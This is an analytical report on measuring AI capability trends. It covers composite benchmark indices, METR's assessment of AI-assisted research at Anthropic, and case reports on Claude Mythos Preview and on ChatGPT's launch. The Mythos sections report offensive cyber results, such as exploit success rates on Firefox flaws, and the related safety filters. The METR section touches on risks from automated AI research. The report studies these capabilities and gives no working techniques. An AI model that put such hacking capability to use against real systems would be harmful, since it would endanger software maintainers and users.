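By early 2026, METR's suite had too few long tasks to measure the best agents properly. Most benchmarks likewise tend to saturate, within one to three years according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, so a single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to show whether progress has changed pace. A composite index lasts longer because it combines many benchmarks, and harder ones take over as easier ones saturate. However, a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 may never have been run on the same benchmark.

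### Comparing models that share no test

Exam boards have this problem when two groups of students sit different papers. Many of them use item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of every student and the difficulty of every question together, from the whole table of results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted it to AI by treating each benchmark as one long question. Their formula is the one that Lewis questioned, with the S-shaped curve written out:

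score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

As before, C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model scores 50% when C equals D.

The invented scores below come from two tests that both have a slope of 0.1.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | Not tested |
| Middle | 90% | 20% |
| New | Not tested | 60% |

By the formula, the middle model's capability is 22 points above the easy test's difficulty and 14 points below the hard test's, so the hard test is 36 points harder. The old model's capability equals the easy test's difficulty, and the new model's is 4 points above the hard test's. The new model is therefore about 40 points more capable than the old one, although they didn't take any of the same tests.

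Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A program adjusted each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. It did not use release dates or training compute, so any smooth trend in the capabilities of successive models was not built into the method.

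Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Benchmark scores determine only the relative positions of the models, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, also gives a 90% range for every model except these two. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

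Benchmark slopes help explain why progress on a single test can look abrupt. Two of the benchmarks in the index, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, have the same estimated difficulty but different slopes, 0.21 and 0.08. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. Someone who followed only ARC-AGI might report a breakthrough when the index would show ordinary progress.

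An ECI point has no meaning outside the index. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a trade-off of combining so many benchmarks, whereas METR's scale uses fewer tests but has a unit people understand. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* reports that, at the index's launch, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

A single number also does not show how models differ across tasks. Ho and colleagues found that their formula predicted most benchmark scores well, but that Claude models did better than predicted on programming and worse on a test involving images. More recent models show similar differences. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. Astra scores 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone, but on software engineering it scores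 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. A high index does not guarantee useful work either, since the two models at the top of the ECI in November 2026 were among the six that failed to meet Hong's standard for an Epoch employee.

### An alarm with many false positives

Ho and colleagues tested whether an index of this kind would reveal an acceleration. They generated artificial benchmark scores for a world where capability suddenly starts growing twice as fast, then had a program look for a single break in the trend. With a moderate amount of noise, the program found the acceleration within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the artificial worlds that had none, and in up to 54% under the worst conditions. They recommend using the method only as an alarm, to be checked against other evidence.

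In the real data, the program placed a break in April 2024. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models gained 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 afterwards. The slope ratio of 1.95 was just short of the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had chosen for an alarm. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar acceleration of 90% in April 2024, and one of 40% in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

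The agreement between the two measures is weaker support than it looks because both depend heavily on programming and other tasks with checkable answers. The flaw in benchmark design that Lewis described could therefore change the slope of both trend lines.

### Eight curves and a test on later models

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared its eight candidate curves by how well they predicted later models. Five of the curves bend upwards. The mildest adds a slow logarithmic acceleration, and the most extreme is a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date.

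Epoch AI applied the curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks and another built from WeirdML. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of models released in the next six months. It then added one more model to the fitted data and repeated this until it reached the end of the data. A flexible curve can fit old data closely and still predict badly, so prediction is a better test than closeness of fit.

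On three of the four measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started above the older trend and then improved two to three times as fast. On any one of those measures, however, several of the upward-bending curves did about as well. The study is therefore much better evidence that progress sped up than of which curve it has followed since. Another weakness is that Epoch AI knew about reasoning models when it chose the curves to test. Each prediction used only earlier scores, but nobody in June 2024 would have thought to give these models their own line.

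Only WeirdML showed no sign of acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on work under such tight limits. But its data cover only about a year of models that predate reasoning models, so they might not show an acceleration even if one had occurred.

If Epoch AI's explanation is right, the acceleration may be much weaker outside mathematics and programming, where companies can check answers automatically and use them for training. The cause is also hard to isolate because models that write out their reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power per question all arrived within a few months of each other.

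### A small step and a steeper slope

Epoch AI repeated the analysis with ECI scores from 1 September 2026. It fitted the lines only to models that set a new record for their type.

| | Non-reasoning models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Period | March 2023 to February 2025 | September 2024 to June 2026 |
| Models | 10 | 13 |
| ECI points gained per year | 6 | 14 |
| Height of the line on 12 September 2024 | 132.6 | 137.3 |

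OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. The lines are 4.7 points apart on that date, which equals about nine months of progress at the older rate. This jump in level is real but modest, well short of the ten years of progress that AI Impacts required for a substantial discontinuity.

The change in slope mattered more than the step in September 2024. The older trend line, extended to June 2026, reaches about 144, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, nearly three years ahead of the trend. The step accounts for about a quarter of this gap, and the steeper slope for nearly all the rest.

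Progress was again very regular after the change. None of the 13 record-setting reasoning models is more than 2.2 points from the line, and the furthest, GPT-5 Pro, is below it by less than two months of progress. If the time horizon doubles with every five points, a gain of 14 points a year would double it every 130 days, almost exactly METR's own figure for models since 2023. This agreement is more a consistency check than independent confirmation, because the five-point conversion came from comparing the same two measures.

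The break would have been hard to recognise when it happened. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, within the 90% range of about 127 to 138 that Epoch AI calculates for the next non-reasoning model at that date. The full version of o1 scored 142.7 in December, about three points above the range. Even then, a forecaster could not have told from these releases whether the slope had changed as well as the level.

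### Doubts about the older trend

The slope of 14 points a year is based on 13 fairly evenly spaced models. The slope of 6 depends heavily on GPT-4, the only record-setting model from 2023 in the fit. The next record-setter, Claude 3 Opus, came almost a year later and scored only 0.3 points higher. Non-reasoning models gained 11 points in the following twelve months.

Refitting the older line without GPT-4 gives a slope of 10.8 points a year. The gap between the lines in September 2024 stays at about five points, but the ratio of their slopes falls from 2.2 to 1.3. The gap is therefore a more robust result than the change in slope, though the slope matters more for forecasts.

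Neither starting point is clearly right. Leaving out GPT-4 starts the line at the end of a lull, just before a fast year. Including it starts the line just after one of the largest improvements on record, which makes the old trend look slow. Epoch AI's September analysis did not use models from before 2023, although its April study had included one version of GPT-3.5. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% range from 121 to 130. If the true score is near the bottom of that range, the lull was partly measurement error.

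The fitted break falls in April 2024, five months before o1. Non-reasoning models may really have sped up in early 2024, as their 11-point gain suggests. The early date could also result from fitting two lines that must join, with no step between them. The reasoning line, extended backwards, meets the older line in February 2024, so such a fit will tend to put the break too early.

Within three families of Meta's Llama models, Ho and colleagues found that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. After accounting for compute, they estimated that better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), just over half of the 0.55 units a year that the best models gained. Compute and algorithms both improve by a roughly constant factor each year, which suggests why a straight line over time is plausible without any single breakthrough.

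### METR's investigation at Anthropic

A different source of evidence appeared in November 2026, when METR published an assessment of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

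Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also remove non-public information from the published text. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was free to disclose the removals and publish its main conclusions. The assessment adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders should not assume that it would resolve the question.

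METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. The main published evidence is the Anthropic ECI (AECI), the company's own version of the index. According to one set of notes on Epoch AI, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores link those benchmarks to the public ones, so the AECI and ECI scales are not comparable.

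METR's slope ratios vary a good deal with the method.

| Analysis of the AECI | Slope ratio since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The main estimate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress at its old rate in a single year, though at the bottom of the range its pace barely changed. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the lower figure may be a poor measure of Anthropic's own progress.

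METR is less certain about the cause. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, without which the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one instead of twice. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR also thinks that factors other than AI contributed to the gains in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI was helping. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that some answers to informal polls put the speed-up as high as twelvefold. METR gave these polls little weight because people had answered without much thought. It also found that AI systems had not yet carried out major model-training work on their own, so whatever help they give comes from making human researchers faster.

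The result surprised some people who follow the field closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

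### One company and the public record

The public ECI shows much less acceleration since October 2025. One reason is that it tracks the best model from any company, while METR's main estimate tracks only Anthropic's models. The next table shows straight-line fits to Epoch AI's September scores before and after the date METR used.

| Record-setting models | Points per year, March 2024 to October 2025 | Points per year, October 2025 to June 2026 | Slope ratio |
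|---|---|---|---|
| From any company | 16.5 | 18.3 | 1.1 |
| From Anthropic, compared only with its own earlier models | 13.2 | 18.9 | 1.4 |

Anthropic's recent pace is almost the same as other developers', but before October 2025 it progressed more slowly than they did. Its first reasoning model on Epoch AI's list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came five months after OpenAI's. In September 2025, its best model was about five points below the overall trend line, or more than four months behind. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was slightly above the line.

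Part of Anthropic's acceleration is therefore catching up with its competitors. EconoTimes reports that METR also warned that Anthropic's comparatively slow earlier growth could have pushed the estimate up. Each line uses only 6 to 11 models, so the ratios are rough. The rate of 18.3 is probably also too high, because it is measured from GPT-5 Pro, the lowest point relative to the long-run line.

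The two indices also include different models. METR used scores from unreleased Anthropic models. Mowshowitz argues that these scores matter a great deal, because a single step at Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, with no lasting change in the rate, could explain the public models' scores but, he thinks, not the scores with the internal models added. Adding them raises the estimated slope ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9, a small change compared with METR's interval, so the argument depends more on the pattern of the new points than on the ratio. The September ECI data do not include Mythos Preview.

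The indices also use different tests. Anthropic's staff can see the AECI's internal benchmarks and may unintentionally make choices that raise scores on them. EconoTimes lists such overfitting among the reasons METR gave for possible overestimation. Internal tests could also be better at separating the strongest models, since public benchmarks get worse at this as they saturate. In that case the public index would understate recent gains.

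If AI assistance explains most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace, it should also have sped up OpenAI and Google to some extent, since they use their models for research too. But a public slope ratio of 1.1 is consistent with only a small speedup, unless the gains are very recent or the companies haven't released their strongest models. METR's ratio of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with a larger one, but it comes from Anthropic's version of the index.

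Further public scores should help, because a company already in the lead can't improve by catching up with others. If Anthropic improved at 1.9 times its earlier public rate, it would gain about 25 points a year. Within six months, that would raise the overall record more than five points above the existing line, over twice the largest deviation from it so far.

Early scores from the autumn do not show this. For models released in September or October 2026, Epoch AI's line predicts scores between 165 and 168. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, which is within that range, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, slightly below it. Both scores may be about a point too high for a fair comparison, since GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 161 in the September data and 162 in Lee's later list.

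## Case report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model above the trend

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, but did not sell it to the public. The company gave access only to selected organisations, mostly ones that maintain important software, and only for security work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The model is the best-documented recent candidate for a jump, because Anthropic tested its own record for a break in the trend and the model can be compared with the company's later ones.

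### A bend based on very few models

In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic split the AECI scores of its record-setting models at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and calculated the slope ratio for each split. The ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

| Split placed at | Points per year before | Points per year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
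| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The ratios differ so much because there are so few data points. After a split at Opus 4.6, the later line covers only two months and includes only one new model. A one-time jump could produce similar ratios without any change in the underlying pace. Suppose capability rises by 13.6 points a year and gains an extra 5.8 points on the day of the announcement, the figures Anthropic later gave. A line from the old trend in February to the new point would then be 3.6 times as steep as the trend, and a line from November would be 2.2 times as steep.

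The model's score is also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks in the index were too easy for it. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a rise from 50% to 53% adds 1.2 points of capability, but a rise from 95% to 98% adds 9.5 points. Small errors in benchmark results near 100% therefore have a large effect on the model's score. Anthropic calls the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. When it changed the data and the method, the bend remained, but its size varied considerably.

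### Anthropic's case against crediting AI

The cause of the bend mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. The slope ratios range from below 2 to above 2. Anthropic concluded that AI assistance had not doubled its pace of progress, and gave four reasons.

Anthropic's most direct reason was that it had interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and they said they had made those gains without significant help from AI. Anthropic acknowledges that this is the reason it can least substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive. It told external reviewers more.

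Another reason was that Anthropic put the model's effect on overall progress at less than twofold. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI, but research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale. Anthropic thought a twofold effect would require a productivity gain about ten times as large. If progress grows as a power of productivity, these figures imply that a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.3. Ryan Greenblatt estimated a factor of about 1.75, much closer to the twofold threshold, so this argument depends on a relationship nobody has measured well.

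In the model's first weeks of internal use, staff also credited it with several major research contributions. Anthropic checked each claim and found the contribution was real but smaller than staff had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified.

Finally, Anthropic pointed out that the slope ratio measures past progress, so any AI help in building Mythos Preview must have come from older models. This is a good reason to think Mythos Preview did not cause the bend, but it does not show how much the older models contributed. They were weaker and probably helped less, but the main evidence for that is a set of interviews outsiders cannot check.

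### Where later models landed

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview and conceded that Opus 4.7 was the weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic fitted a straight line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the line, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at that pace.

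The five-month lead is a rough estimate. In June, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a score of 158.9, with a 95% interval of 156.2 to 162.8. With an error of that size, the lead could be anywhere from about three to nine months, not counting any error in the trend line.

Anthropic recalculates all its scores whenever it adds new models, so the scores in the next table are comparable only within a row.

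| Model (2026) | AECI result | Compared with | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, April | 1.0 above the old line | Mythos Preview, 5.8 above | On the old line |
| Opus 4.8, May | 155.5 | Mythos Preview, 158.3 | On the old line |
| Mythos 5, June | 161.3 | Mythos Preview, 158.9 | Above it |
| Opus 5, July | 162.1 | Mythos 5, 161.3 | Above it |

Mythos 5 provides the best test of whether Mythos Preview started a faster trend. If it did, Mythos 5 should have been even further above the old line. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, the model scored 2.4 points more nine weeks later than Mythos Preview had. At the old pace, the gain would have been 2.3 points, and at twice that pace, 4.7. Anthropic interprets the record as a single upward shift in the old trend line. The scores fit this interpretation almost exactly, but each score is uncertain by three or four points,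 so one comparison can't rule out a faster pace.

Opus 5 was the first model in the cheaper Opus range to score above the old trend line. Anthropic did not read this as a further change of slope, but called the evidence inconclusive. Mythos 5.1 then scored 162.0, which Anthropic says is roughly on the trend since Mythos Preview. That is less than a point above Mythos 5, while the old pace would have added about three points by early September. The scores come from different calculations, but they show no sign of acceleration among the released models.

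### A clearer jump in hacking

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely because of its hacking skills. An attacker has to find a weakness in software and then exploit it, for example to run programs on someone else's computer. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines these two abilities separately.

Epoch AI measured exploitation by combining about fifteen benchmarks into a cybersecurity version of its index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

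One of Anthropic's own tests shows how large a lead of several months can look. Each model ran without safeguards and tried to exploit known flaws in part of Firefox, with some of the browser's usual defences removed. The figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8.

| Model | Full working exploit | At least partial control |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 8.8% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.2% | 35.2% |
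| Opus 4.8 | 8.8% | 68.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 70.8% | 86.8% |

Mythos Preview is far ahead of every other model in full exploits, including Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released seven weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Its odds of achieving a full exploit were 25 times those of Opus 4.8, but its odds of gaining at least partial control were only three times as high. This difference resembles the exact-match effect in arithmetic, because an exploit works only if every part works. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws, although it still did better than earlier models when Anthropic removed them.

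### Finding flaws and spending more to find them

The evidence on finding weaknesses is less clear. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations, including some that had access to Mythos Preview. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But spending on the search rose at the same time. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for its models, and OpenAI had a similar programme. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The startup AISLE claims that some small, openly available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

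Mythos Preview had less impressive results on curl, a widely used library for transferring data, where it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than earlier tools had. However, curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it. The result suggests those scanners had left little to find, but it can't show how Mythos Preview compares with them on less thoroughly checked software.

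Another of Anthropic's tests gives some evidence of a real improvement. The company gave models about 830 starting points in open-source software where it knew a crash was possible, with no clues about the flaw. Mythos Preview caused at least a memory-related crash on 76.7% of them, compared with 38.5% for Opus 4.8. The test was internal, but more spending on Project Glasswing cannot explain the difference. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main practical advantages in this area are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious.

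### Two versions under one name

Some people disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was a jump because they were discussing different versions of it. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal version from the stronger one that Anthropic's partners received in April. The early version was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, so people who relied on its results had good reason to doubt claims of a jump.

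Others compared the April version with GPT-5.5 on benchmarks that both had nearly saturated, but newer, harder benchmarks separated the two models. AISI also found that the April version took over one of its simulated networks in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten.

### Explanations for the lead

The simplest explanation for Mythos Preview's lead is that the model is larger. Mowshowitz attributes the lead to this in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, since Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on the old line. Anthropic doesn't disclose its models' sizes, but *Behold Mythos!* reports that Mythos 5 costs twice as much to use as the Opus models, which is consistent with a larger model. If size is the main cause, Mythos Preview, like AlphaGo, might fall on the trend when plotted against resources.

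Size alone does not explain Opus 5's ability. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz says it is about as capable as the Mythos models at half the price. Anthropic had therefore reached that level by July, probably with a smaller model. This fits the company's statement that it had made specific research advances, which it may have applied to the Opus models later. Anthropic may also have trained Opus 5 on a Mythos model's output, in which case Opus 5's success would not show that size was unnecessary. A combination of greater size and better methods seems most likely, but outsiders can't estimate how much each contributed.

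The choice of benchmarks may have exaggerated the lead but probably did not create it. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, which consists mainly of other organisations' benchmarks, also puts the model months ahead, though only in that one field. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon, at least 16 hours, is too imprecise to confirm or refute a jump.

On some individual tests, Mythos Preview seems to continue the earlier trend. In one, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model. When Anthropic repeated this test in June on identical hardware, Opus 4.5 achieved a 16-fold speed-up, Opus 4.6 31-fold and Mythos Preview 61-fold. The models came out two to two and a half months apart, and each new one roughly doubled the previous model's result.

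Part of the lead over Anthropic's old trend may also reflect the company catching up with its competitors. A lasting acceleration is harder to rule out, since METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. A 5.8-point step would by itself raise the average pace over one year by a factor of about 1.4, which could explain much of the estimated doubling but not all. Anthropic's August risk report also mentioned early signs of a possible acceleration. If we consider only the released models, a one-off step of about five months fits better than a lasting acceleration.

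### A lead of months and the decision to release

A five-month lead is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but it changed what Anthropic was willing to release. Before letting staff use an early version widely in February, the company held a 24-hour safety review, its first such review for any model. It then kept the finished model from the public while it worked on filters to block dangerous requests.

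Anthropic tried such filters on weaker models first. *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7* quotes the company as hoping that their use on that model would help it work towards a broad release of models like Mythos. The filters cut Opus 4.8's success at reproducing known software flaws from 78.8% to 1.0%. On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5 but with filters that can pass requests about hacking and biology to Opus 4.8.

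On the old trend, Anthropic would have reached Mythos Preview's general level of ability in about September, three months after its filters were ready in June. Instead, the model arrived two months before the filters. Anthropic might have built them more slowly without Mythos Preview, but a company planning from the trend in February would have expected much more time. Anthropic also states that its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model, so it could have sold Mythos Preview in April under the same policy.

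## Case report on ChatGPT's release

Claude Mythos Preview was a step up in ability, but only a few selected organisations could use it. ChatGPT was closer to the opposite, because it gave the public a kind of model that software developers had already had for most of a year. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and within about two months it had an estimated 100 million users. Many people took the launch for a sudden leap in AI, so it is a useful example of the difference between what models can do and what the public knows about them.

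### The steps from GPT-3 to ChatGPT

OpenAI reached ChatGPT through a series of releases over two and a half years.

| Date | Release | What it added | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | A much larger model trained to continue text | Developers, at first from a waiting list |
| 2021 | Codex | Further training on computer code | Programmers and developers |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT | Training on people's example answers and ratings | Developers |
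| March 2022 | text-davinci-002 | A newer base model, GPT-3.5, trained on both text and code | Developers |
| November 2022 | text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning from human ratings, applied to GPT-3.5 | Developers |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | Training on conversations, and a chat page | The public, free |

The last two steps came at almost the same time. VentureBeat reported on both together and explained that text-davinci-002 had learned by imitating good answers, whereas text-davinci-003 used reinforcement learning from human ratings. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a sibling of InstructGPT and said it had trained both with the same methods. The main addition was conversations in which human trainers played both the user and the assistant.

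Most people saw none of the steps between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. OpenAI had not announced GPT-3.5 before ChatGPT appeared, according to *While anticipation builds for GPT-4, OpenAI quietly releases GPT-3.5*. Steady progress would have looked like a leap to someone who read about GPT-3 in 2020 and saw nothing more until ChatGPT, over two years later.

### What human ratings changed

The best-measured change in this series came with InstructGPT. GPT-3 often continued a request instead of carrying it out. When researchers asked both models in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT began telling the story.

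Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI trained it. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each prompt. From these rankings the team trained a second model, called a reward model, to give every answer a score r such that

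chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Finally, reinforcement learning trained the language model to write answers that scored higher. The three stages used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts. For the largest version, reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the compute OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

Contractors then compared the models' answers to new prompts from OpenAI's customers, and preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, which was the same size, 85% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. By this measure, the extra training improved the answers more than a 135-fold increase in size did. A company that tripled its training compute every year and used the same amount of text for each model would take about four and a half years to make that increase.

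Part of InstructGPT's lead came from how badly GPT-3 responds to a plain request. Two of the researchers each spent an hour competing to find the best text to put in front of the prompts. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but to GPT-3 with the winning text only 71% of the time. In the formula above, those shares correspond to differences in r of 1.73 and 0.90, so about two hours of trial and error recovered roughly half of the gain. GPT-3 evidently had much of the ability already, as with other gains from better prompting. But contractors still preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 with the extra text.

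Results on standard benchmarks were very different. The first version of the training lowered scores on several reading and translation tests, and mixing ordinary training text back in removed much, but not all, of the loss. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could use feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence. GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the largest InstructGPT 35.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. InstructGPT did improve on truthfulness. When an answer was supposed to use only the information supplied, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

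Ouyang and colleagues think benchmarks missed most of the gain because they test classification and question answering, which a program can grade easily but which made up only about 18% of what customers wanted. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

Human preference is an imperfect test too. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and many of those who judged the models had also supplied the training data. But a separate group who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the improvement was probably real. It came ten months before ChatGPT and caused no comparable public reaction.

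### A quiet launch

OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to become so popular. The day before the launch, it presented ChatGPT to a reporter as an incremental update to InstructGPT, according to an MIT Technology Review article that the blog mesazona (2023) reposted. Willison (2023) quotes an account of a betting pool in which employees guessed how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced that ChatGPT had passed one million users within five days.

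Early testing had given some sign of ChatGPT's appeal. The Verge (2024) reports that about 10% of the early testers used it every day, and that two of them, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. The team later saw this as evidence that the product might last. Ten percent of a small group of invited testers is weak evidence for a forecast, but unlike benchmark results, it came from observing people use the system.

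The figure of 100 million users is an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reports that the analysts used data from Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic. Those data showed about 13 million different visitors a day in January 2023. *ChatGPT may be fastest-growing app of all time, UBS Says* (Urgent Communications) reports that UBS put the monthly total at 123 million, 116% more than in December, which implies a December total of about 57 million.

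These are counts of website visitors, so someone who used both a phone and a laptop could be counted twice. UBS noted that TikTok had taken about nine months to reach 100 million users and Instagram two and a half years. That comparison is also rough, because those figures came from Sensor Tower, which tracks mobile apps. People have to install an app, whereas anyone could try ChatGPT by opening a web page and signing up. But even if the estimate was twice the true number, one more month of growth at the same rate would have brought ChatGPT to 100 million users in about three months, still much sooner than TikTok or Instagram.

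### Surprise among the builders and alarm at Google

*The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) reports how four members of the ChatGPT team reacted to its release. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had expected ChatGPT to gain a following but not to become so popular. He said that its raw abilities on standard benchmarks did not differ much from those of earlier models, but that it was easier to use. Jan Leike, who led the team working to make models do what people want, said developers had had the same basic models for almost a year. He could not explain why ChatGPT had spread so fast.

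People who build a product rarely have a reason to play down how new it is, so these statements are fairly strong evidence against a leap in ability that November, though a smaller improvement is still possible. Liam Fedus, who also helped build ChatGPT, said that the conversational training data had improved it a great deal. In an example from OpenAI's launch post, a user asks about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT replied that Columbus had enjoyed the visit, while ChatGPT replied that he died in 1506. OpenAI chose the example and published no figures for how often ChatGPT gave the better answer.

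Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar point. In *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*, he said ChatGPT used familiar techniques but was "well put together". He added that Google, Meta and half a dozen startups had very similar models. Popular Science said this was a fair point but asked where those models were, since the public had hardly seen them.

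Grant and Metz reported that Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The company moved staff from several departments to new AI products, although it already had LaMDA, a chatbot that Grant and Metz thought could rival ChatGPT. Google had reason to hold LaMDA back because chatbots mixed fact with fiction and could produce hateful text, which might damage a trusted brand. Chatbots also gave people less reason to click on advertisements, the source of more than 80% of Google's revenue. By January, Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year, according to a New York Times report quoted by Slashdot.

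Investment followed just as quickly. *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative'* (Carpenter, 2023) covered LeCun's remarks alongside reports that Microsoft would invest another $10 billion in OpenAI. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered a temporary block on ChatGPT.

### Similar systems that caused no such shock

Several other systems from 2022 help to narrow down what made the difference.

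| System | Built for conversation | Reinforcement learning from human ratings | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | Yes | No | A restricted demonstration |
| BlenderBot 3 (Meta), August | Yes | No | Free in the United States |
| Galactica (Meta), November | No | No | Free, for about three days |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI), November | No | Yes | Developer accounts |
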